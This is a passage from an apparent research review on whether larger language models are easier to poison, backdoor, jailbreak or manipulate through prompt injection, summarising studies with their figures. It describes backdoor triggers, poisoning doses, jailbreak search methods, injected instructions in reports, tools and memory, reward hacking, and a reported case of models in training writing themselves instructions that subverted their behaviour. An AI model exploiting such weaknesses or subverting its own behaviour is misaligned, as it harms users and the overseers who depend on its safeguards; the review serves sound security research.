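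Clean text probably weakens a backdoor so little because it almost never contains the trigger. It gives the model almost no examples of the right response to the trigger, and can weaken the backdoor mainly by happening to change the parameters that store it. Clean text would do more to weaken a planted falsehood about a well-known company, because it would include many accurate statements about that company.

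Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The same number of poisoned examples also worked about equally well after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean training data.

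The result was similar when they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models scale up, because a larger training dataset gives attackers more places to plant documents, while the number they need to plant stays about the same. This advantage comes from the size of the dataset rather than the number of parameters, so a small model trained on the same dataset would give attackers just as many places.

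### When the clean data stay the same

Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor made an agent issue a malicious command, instead kept both the number of training tokens (100 billion) and the amount of poison fixed. In the stronger of their two conditions, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. In the weaker one, it was an unusual string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read. The table gives the average percentage success over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

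| Parameters | Stronger condition, at least one success in 32 tries | Stronger condition, single try | Weaker condition, at least one success in 32 tries | Weaker condition, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 |

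In the stronger condition, the largest model's success rate on a single try was more than 70 times the smallest model's, and all three runs of the largest model had higher success rates than every run of the smaller models. The trend is less certain in the weaker condition, where the results for the two larger models overlap. How the poison was written mattered at least as much as model size. With a different design and the same amount of poison, the largest model's success rate was only 3.2% in the stronger condition and 0.0% in the weaker.

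This is the clearest evidence that a larger network can itself be easier to poison. But it covers only a sevenfold range of model sizes, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the trend in the largest commercial models would take far more computing power than they had.

Their backdoor was much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish, and it had to survive several stages of clean post-training. The models trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the number in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, yet the smallest model rarely issued the command.

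The amount of poison also mattered more. In a single run of the largest model in the weaker condition, the success rate was 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the training data, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to chance. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to teach a model a simple behaviour but not a complicated one. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

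Ordinary ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. Before post-training, the poisoned models' average scores on five standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean models' scores at every size. After post-training, the largest poisoned model chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for its clean counterpart. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

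### Poisoned fine-tuning in 24 models

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which gives an attacker another chance to poison it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. At the lowest non-zero rate, 25 examples were poisoned, and the model trained on each of them five times.

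They used three kinds of poison. One taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught a hostile view of a politician, and the third taught them to write insecure code under a particular condition. An automated judge scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then fitted the equation

learned score = family effect + poisoning-rate effect + β × log(number of parameters).

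The family effect accounts for differences between model families, so β mainly reflects differences between larger and smaller models in the same family. A positive β means larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if size had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

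| Behaviour | β after one pass | *p* | β after five passes | *p* | Passes with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.001 | All five |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.402 | 0.040 | 0.022 | Fourth and fifth |
| Insecure code under a condition | 0.017 | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.129 | None |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size raises the learned score after five passes by about 0.15 for harmful answers, 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for insecure code. These are moderate effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Insecure code was the only true backdoor of the three, and its link with size was not statistically significant.

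The scores for harmful answers also depend partly on the model's ability, because the judge gave higher marks to answers that were specific and convincing, as well as to those that did not refuse. If poisoning removed the refusals of a small and a large model equally, the large one could still score higher because it writes better answers. The scores are a good guide to how much harm a poisoned model could do, but a less direct measure of how easily poisoning changes its behaviour.

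One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. After five passes, Bowen and colleagues estimated its β at −0.063 for harmful answers, with about a 96% probability that the trend was truly negative, and at −0.141 for political bias, with a probability over 99.9%. For insecure code, the probability was only 64%. These estimates account for the researchers having singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results.

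The smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so Gemma 2's trend may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant large ones. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, could be responsible. When they left Gemma 2 out, the link between size and vulnerability was significant for all three behaviours after every pass, except for insecure code after the first pass. But removing the one family that contradicts a trend will make the trend look stronger, so the results with all eight families are the fairer test.

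Earlier evidence was mixed too. Bowen and colleagues describe two experiments by Wan and colleagues (2023) on language models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one, poisoning made the smallest model label negative documents as positive 40% of the time, and the two larger models did so nearly 100% of the time. In the other, poisoning was meant to worsen the models' answers on new tasks, and the largest model was least affected. The experiments used only three models from one family and included no statistical tests, so they could not establish whether larger models are easier to poison.

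### Studies that find no steady trend

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test methods of finding hidden triggers. They started from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor of each type.

| Planted behaviour | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | OLMo, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 12 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
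|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Calling harmful requests safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Hostility to a named person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The success rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with size in any row. The models come from four families, so differences in their design and earlier training could hide an effect of size. But the three Llama models show no consistent pattern either. From the smallest to the largest, the success rate went from 38% to 82% to 40% for harmful answers, and from 83% to 71% to 8% for negative tone. These three models come from different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

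The rates of harmful answers with the trigger should also be compared with the rates without it. The backdoored Gemma model answered 45% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger added only 34 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered none without the trigger, which added 40 points. By that measure, the backdoor had a slightly larger effect on the Llama model, even though its success rate there was only about half as high.

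Hughes and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in ability tests. Average scores barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to about 10 points in some backdoored models. The researchers measured this shift by comparing each model with a version fine-tuned on the same data without poison, and someone checking a downloaded model would usually not have that version.

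Smaller experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gave uneven results. Five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters were trained to carry out a malicious operation when a trigger appeared. When half the training examples were poisoned, the attack always worked. But the smallest model misbehaved without the trigger in only 5% of tests, compared with 70% to 100% for the larger ones. The larger models had learned to misbehave in general, which would make the attack easier to notice.

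When the share of poisoned data fell to about 17%, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the smallest model and between 0% and 70% of the time on the others. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per model, so moderate differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also tried an attack in which a backdoor planted in one language carries over to others. Other researchers had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Some attacks may need a model that is good at connecting what it learns across languages.

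In one comparison within a single model family, larger models were steadily easier to poison. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, poisoned models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to make them add hidden flaws to chip designs. The average success rate of three attacks rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion, and all three followed the same trend. The researchers attribute the rise to larger models' greater capacity to memorise the planted patterns, though they did not test this explanation separately.

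The same experiments show that model size can matter little once a defence is in place. Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of any wording in a request that does not affect what the chip must do. This cut the average attack success rate to 3.21% for the smallest model and 4.27% for the largest. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence might get around it by hiding a trigger in the essential part of a request.

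### How long backdoors last

A backdoor planted early in training is useful to an attacker only if it survives the training that follows. To test whether backdoors survive, Souly and colleagues continued training their English-to-German models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Every version of the attack started with a success rate near 100%, which then fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

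Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For the Pythia model, similar training brought the rate close to zero. A developer would need to know that the model might wrongly answer in German, but would not need to know the trigger. Neither experiment compared models of different sizes.

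Hu and colleagues compared models of three sizes. In the stronger condition, the average success rate just after pretraining was 8.0% for the smallest model, 2.9% for the middle one and 30.2% for the largest, though results for the largest ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. After instruction tuning, the averages were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. Two more stages of post-training, one using preferences about safe answers and one rewarding correct commands, changed these averages very little.

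Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their results fit this idea but do not prove it. Before instruction tuning, the models had not learned the chat format used in the test, so their low scores at that stage do not measure how well they had learned the backdoor. The largest model may have retained more of the backdoor, or it may have learned it better to begin with.

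Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the larger models lost more of a planted brand preference during instruction tuning than the smallest one did. That poison had no secret trigger, so ordinary instruction tuning may have affected the preference directly, whereas it would rarely affect a behaviour that appears only after an unusual string.

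### Faster learning or weaker safety training

Bowen and colleagues offer two reasons why larger models might be easier to poison. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they may need fewer poisoned ones, or their safety training may be easier to undo. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviours from the same number of examples. If greater size sped up both kinds of learning equally, the first reason would be enough to explain the trend.

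The results of Hu and colleagues favour the explanation that larger models learn faster. They planted the poison before any safety training, so the poison had no safety training to undo. The political bias in Bowen's experiments also supports this explanation, though less clearly, since safety training may also discourage one-sided political answers. Larger models could also show a similar pattern because they retain more of what they learn. Eichin and colleagues found that larger Pythia models forgot less of the text they had memorised.

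Faster learning can also explain why model size made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments but a large difference in Hu and colleagues'. Suppose a small model needs 240 documents to learn to write gibberish after a trigger, and a large model needs 120. An attack with 250 documents works on both, and one with 100 works on neither, as Souly and colleagues found. Now suppose a harder behaviour takes 600,000 documents in the small model and 300,000 in the large one. An attack with 500,000, about the number that Hu and colleagues planted, would work only on the large model. The large model needs half as many documents in both cases, but this changes the result only when the attack uses enough documents for the large model and too few for the small one.

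The thresholds in this example are invented, and no one has measured real ones for the same attack at several model sizes while holding the clean data constant. Such an experiment would show how much less poison an attacker needs for a larger model. Faster learning could also help a model's developers, since a larger model might need fewer examples to learn a defence. Whichever explanation is right, Gemma 2 shows that size does not determine the outcome.

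The evidence for weaker safety training comes mainly from the harmful-answer experiments, where Bowen and colleagues found the strongest link with size. That link would also appear if larger models learned faster or wrote more convincing answers. A fairer test would score only whether each model refused and use models that refused equally often before poisoning.

### Random corruption

Poison can also damage a model without giving an attacker control over what it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε the share of corrupted tokens, their results roughly follow

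Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*.

*C* sets the overall amount of damage, and *a* sets how quickly the damage falls as the corruption becomes rarer. At the same stage of training, both were higher in larger models. Both also changed as training continued, so the result of comparing model sizes depends on the stage of training.

A larger model with a higher *C* can still be less affected than a smaller model at low levels of corruption. In an invented example, a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, and a large one has *C* = 2 and *a* = 1.1. With 20% corruption, perplexity rises by about 28% in the small model and 34% in the large one, but with 1% corruption, it rises by 2.5% in the small model and only 1.3% in the large one.

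The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument gives *a* = 2. Corrupting a small share ε of the text should shift the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε², and halving the corruption should cut the damage to a quarter.

Halder and colleagues show that the argument can fail when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In their solvable model, each example provides information about one coordinate, and training limits the influence of extreme examples. A looser limit keeps more of the useful information but also gives poisoned examples more influence. The best compromise depends on ε, which produces exponents other than 2.

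The exponent also depends on the amount of data per coordinate. When each coordinate has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can ruin it, so ε determines how many coordinates are ruined. When each has plenty, the clean examples dilute the poison in every coordinate. At one frequency of extreme examples, *a* is 0.5 with little data and 1 with ample data. Removing 99% of the poison would cut the damage by 90% in the first case and 99% in the second.

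If the number of coordinates represents the number of parameters, enlarging a model without adding data could make it more sensitive to small amounts of random corruption. Enlarging both in proportion would keep the ratio of parameters to data the same. Applying this to real language models requires further assumptions, which Halder and colleagues leave for future work. They also poisoned a larger share of their data than backdoor studies do, and they call for more experiments with very light corruption.

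## Whether larger language models resist hostile prompts better

An attacker who cannot access a model's training data can still try to manipulate the trained model through its prompt. Howe and colleagues studied this in models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and varied how much computation was used to attack and defend them.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 base models into classifiers by training each one on 20,000 examples of a task. Replacing the output layer shrank the smallest Pythia model from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million. The Pythia models learned six tasks:

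- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review was positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords matched
- deciding which of two words was longer

Qwen2.5 models learned the first four tasks. A seventh task required Qwen2.5 chat models to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers allow a fairer comparison of sizes, because even the smallest classified 98% of the emails and 86% of the film reviews correctly before any attack. Each attack added a short piece of meaningless text to the end of the input. One attack chose the text at random, and two searched for text that would push the model towards a wrong answer.

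Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the success rate of a gradient-guided search fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, the same attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Gleave, one of the researchers, called the effect of size weak because even a large improvement took a roughly thousandfold increase in parameters.

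Robustness on the refusal task rose steadily with model size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

Other comparisons of chat models show a less clear trend. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, which could be chance with so few models (*p* = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but 18.4% of the time against a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models with the same training fail on different prompts, so testing one model of each size on a short list of prompts can give a misleading trend.

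### How success grows with the attacker's effort

Howe and colleagues found a much more regular pattern when they varied the attacker's computation. If *p* is the success rate and *K* the computation spent, their results roughly follow

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *c* × *K*^*a*,

where *c* and *a* depend on the model, task and attack. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and an attack works 10% of the time. Four times as much computation doubles the odds, which raises the success rate to about 18%. A hundred times as much raises it to about 53%.

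Larger Pythia models took more search steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models took a similar number at every size. The attacker has to run the model at each step, which takes more computation for a larger model, so attacking larger models always took more computation in total. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the model. By this measure, larger models were usually still harder to attack, and extra computation often helped the attacker less against them. One exception was an attack on spam classifiers in which extra computation helped the attacker more against larger models.

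### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist the attacks. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. They made the attacks stronger during training because a fixed attack would soon have stopped working. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce it in image classifiers.

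Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. For instance, a model that is ten times larger and needs half as many examples would use about five times as much computation. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it.

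Developers cannot know in advance which attacks a model will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Which models benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search, text at the end | Same attack with twice as many steps | All sizes |
| Gradient-guided search, text at the end | A different, weaker search | All sizes |
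| Gradient-guided search, text at the end | Text inserted 90% of the way through | Mainly larger models |
| Gradient-guided search, text at the end | Text at the start | No size reliably |
| Random text | Gradient-guided search | Mainly smaller models |

When the meaningless text was moved to shortly before the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Larger models therefore generalised better to this slightly different attack, but size did not help when the text was moved to the start. Training on random text lowered the stronger search's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models were still learning simple lessons that the larger ones no longer needed.

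### The balance of attack and defence

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If *D* is the computation spent on defence, the attacker's cost *A* grows roughly as

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*,

where *s* is the slope of the line when both costs are on logarithmic scales. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence doubles the attacker's cost. Every slope they measured was below 1, so attackers gained ground when both sides doubled their spending.

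With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the resources used for defence multiplies the resources an attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The developer has to use four times the resources to double what the attacker needs, and 100 times the resources to increase it tenfold. The slopes were even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

In his 2024 talk, Gleave had described a slope of about 1, but said that defence already took orders of magnitude more compute than attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, because adversarial training is done once and protects a model against everyone, while the attack figure covers only one input. A developer could use a million times as much compute as one attacker and still use less than all the attackers combined if enough people attack the model. This advantage shrinks if attackers can share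 text that works.

Howe and colleagues think larger models might eventually favour the defender because, when the defender used the same amount of compute, attackers needed more compute against larger models. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and also uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training. If the compute an attacker needs grows with the square root of the training compute (a slope of 0.5), the extra training alone multiplies it by about 3.2. If the larger size multiplies it by more than another 3.2, the attacker needs over ten times as much compute and the balance shifts towards the defender. If this continued as models grew, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

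This is a projection from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the attacker still had the advantage at every size tested. Howe and colleagues used a simple form of adversarial training and suggest that more efficient forms could improve the slope for defenders. Better attacks could worsen it.

### What it costs to break a larger chat model

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it took to make chat models comply with 200 harmful requests. They compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes under three classes of attack. One used gradients to search for meaningless text, another had a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and the third used ready-made templates. The table shows how many trillions of operations were needed to reach a 50% success rate, and the percentage success rate within ten steps.

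| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 3 billion | Cost, 7 billion | Success, 0.5 billion | Success, 3 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99 | 81 | 73 |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99 | 98 | 94 |

Gradient-guided search took 20 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest, and it succeeded less often. The other two attacks took 2.5 and 2.8 times as much effort and still nearly always worked. Since an attacker can choose the easiest method, the increase in effort from 8.2 to 22.8 is a better guide to how much protection size gave than the 20-fold increase.

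Much of the 20-fold increase also comes from the extra computation needed to run a model with 14 times as many parameters. The total computation is still modest. The gradient-guided experiments took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker can avoid part of this computation by searching on a small model and using the resulting text on a large one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues searched on a half-billion-parameter model and used the text on a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, 15% of the attacks worked.

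Post-training mattered more than size for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tülu 3, all with 8 billion parameters. Templates succeeded 100% of the time on the base model and 50% after instruction tuning. The rate rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and to 90% after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The last two stages raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, while a 14-fold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 changed it by only 5.

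Extra safety training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more resistant to one attack but not to another. Rewritten requests succeeded against it 75% of the time, compared with 98% for the standard version. But gradient-guided search succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the standard version. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which had covered hostile prompts in natural language but not meaningless text.

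The most capable models resist most attacks, but some still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive search jailbroke three recent Anthropic models at rates of 9.7% to 12.1%, and that robustness did not improve steadily across versions.

### Crude attacks and meaningful ones

In his 2024 talk, Gleave guessed that adversarial training could eventually deal with meaningless text, but that attacks resembling social engineering might work better as models became more capable. Wang, He and colleagues found some support for this in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2026). They tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 types of prompt, including plain requests.

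Model size had almost no correlation with the average success rate of the attacks (+0.11). But two attacks that place the request in meaningful text tended to succeed more often on larger models, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. The table shows success rates in percent for some of these models and for two larger ones that Wang and colleagues added for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Meaningless text | Meaningful attack A | Meaningful attack B |
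|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 12.9 | 32.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 14.3 | 15.1 | 72.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.7 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9 | 20.9 | 48.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 95.7 |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 75.7 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 80.0 |
| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 18.6 | 28.9 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

The larger StableLM model was far better at refusing plain requests and ignoring meaningless text, but more vulnerable to both meaningful attacks. Attack B worked better on larger models in all three families, but attack A worked only 10% of the time on the largest Qwen3 model. The meaningless text in the table came from a fairly weak search. Howe and colleagues also used a gradient-guided search, which worked about equally well on the two Qwen2.5 models (55.7% and 54.3%).

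Wang and colleagues attribute larger models' vulnerability to better comprehension. A model has to understand an elaborate prompt to be persuaded by it, and small models often lost track of the request and gave irrelevant replies. In one family of very small models, multi-turn attacks worked less than 10% of the time, even though plain requests worked more than half the time. Even successful attacks on small models often produced repetitive replies of little practical use.

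A weak model is safer only against attackers who need it to do something difficult, and it is an easier target for those who just want a wrong answer. *Bigger Is Safer* tested the second kind of attack on 21 pretrained models by corrupting the worked examples in their prompts. Models that scored below 70% with clean examples could withstand almost no corruption, whatever their size. Among the Qwen models that could do the task, larger ones withstood more.

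Wang and colleagues compared models from 15 families, so differences in training could account for part of the correlations they found. Models trained on more text resisted plain requests better, with a correlation of −0.49, but did not resist the most advanced attacks any better. Preference training seemed to make MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, easier to attack, as it had with Tülu 3. It raised the average attack success rate on MiniCPM from 41.7% to 60.5%.

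### Reward models and safety filters

People may also attack reward models and the filters that screen text. A reward model can also fail during training, when the model trained on its scores learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

Larger reward models do not reliably resist manipulation better than smaller ones. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of one good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.53% to 84.07%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters.

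Much larger reward models are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes successful attacks on models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Each had different weaknesses, and attacks did not transfer between the two largest. The experiments don't measure whether larger reward models resist attacks better.

Some safety filters classified prompts less accurately at larger sizes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of prompts correctly with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion. These figures cover only two pairs of models, and they measure accuracy on a fixed set of prompts, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the filter.

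Targeted training can make a model of a given size much more resistant to attack, but mainly to the attacks the training covers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested several kinds of adversarial training on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Training against gradient-guided word swaps cut the success rate of those attacks from 95.3% to 68.3%, but the rate for inserted sentences only fell from 2.33% to 2.04%. Training against inserted sentences cut their rate to 0.03%. Combining training methods reduced the rates to 64.7% for word swaps and 0.03% for inserted sentences.

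The word-swap attacks could run for up to 512 steps and tried 256 candidates at each step. In a test on a search model, a smaller attack budget made adversarial training look much more effective than it was, just as short attacks do with image classifiers.

### Harmless rewording and negation

A model that depends on exact wording can fail even if nobody is attacking it. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to school mathematics problems and gave both versions to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems where a model got one version right and the other wrong, based on about 100 problems for each type of change.

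| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 types | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Stability improved with size up to 70 billion parameters, but the largest model was no more stable than the middle one. There were so few problems of each type that differences of a few points between those two models could be due to chance.

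Negation remained difficult at every size. Unlike the other changes, it often alters the correct answer. If a problem states that Tom did not give away three apples, a model that subtracts them anyway, as in the familiar version, will be wrong. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret such mistakes as a sign of memorisation. Models trained to reason before answering did better on these problems, with a rate of 7% for GPT-5 and 9% for DeepSeek R1. On a test of following instructions, however, negation caused changes in 23% of cases for both, close to the 24% for the largest Llama model.

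In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) searched for word replacements that would make a chosen model answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. Edits targeting the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The same edits lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version by 8 points and that of the 1-billion-parameter version by 3.

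Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some changes. But the search behind this conclusion targeted only the largest model, which gave the smaller ones an unfair advantage. When they targeted the 3-billion-parameter model instead, it lost as much accuracy as the largest model had. Its accuracy fell 17 points, from 59% to 42%, while the largest model's had fallen from 69% to 52%. Changes to individual characters lowered each model's accuracy by 8 points when it was the target.

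## New ways to attack a model that come with greater ability

A more capable model can browse the web, read pictures, run programs and keep notes, and an attacker can exploit each of these abilities only in a model that has it. A model that cannot follow an instruction buried in a document is safe from that attack, but the same limitation makes it a poor assistant. Experiments that use the same prompts on small and large models do not measure the vulnerabilities that come with added abilities.

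### Abilities as channels

Prompt injection exploits a model's ability to follow instructions. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a report, and one line of the report is an instruction to send a password to an outside address. A weak model might copy the line into its summary, while one that follows instructions well might send the password. The user's request and the report reach the model as a single stream of text, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow.

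A model's context is the text it can take in at once. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of security threats, puts the limit for leading models at over a million tokens. An attacker can use that space for hundreds of worked examples of bad behaviour, such as sums that are all answered "42", until the model continues the pattern. A model with room for only a few examples is not open to this attack.

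A model that can process images can also be manipulated through them. For example, a seller could alter a product photo so that a shopping assistant mistakes a cheap copy for the original. This attack wouldn't work on a model that reads only text.

Tools let a model act on what it reads. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 demonstration in Slack, a workplace chat service, where instructions planted in a public channel could make the AI assistant leak data from private ones. A malicious tool can also attack the model, since the model reads whatever the tool returns. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

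Stored memory allows an attack to outlast the conversation. If a web page gets an assistant to save an instruction to always recommend a certain brand, that instruction can influence its answers weeks later. Memory can also carry unwanted instructions without an attacker. Agents often summarise their earlier work when they run out of context, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in 2026 that OpenAI had caught models in training using these summaries to give themselves instructions that subverted their own behaviour.

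In each case, an attack works only if the model is able to do what the attacker wants and fails to resist. If *c* is the chance that it is able and *r* is the chance that an able model resists, the success rate is

*c* × (1 − *r*).

In an invented example, a small model has *c* = 10% and *r* = 20%, so attacks succeed 8% of the time. They succeed 45% of the time on a medium model with *c* = 90% and *r* = 50%, but only about 5% of the time on a large model with *c* = 99% and *r* = 95%. Greater ability can therefore make a model easier to attack at first, then harder if resistance rises enough.

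### Inverse scaling and its reversals

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) tested the winning tasks on models from several developers, each trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations. "Larger" meant more training computation, which could come from more parameters, more data or both, so the results do not isolate the effect of parameter count.

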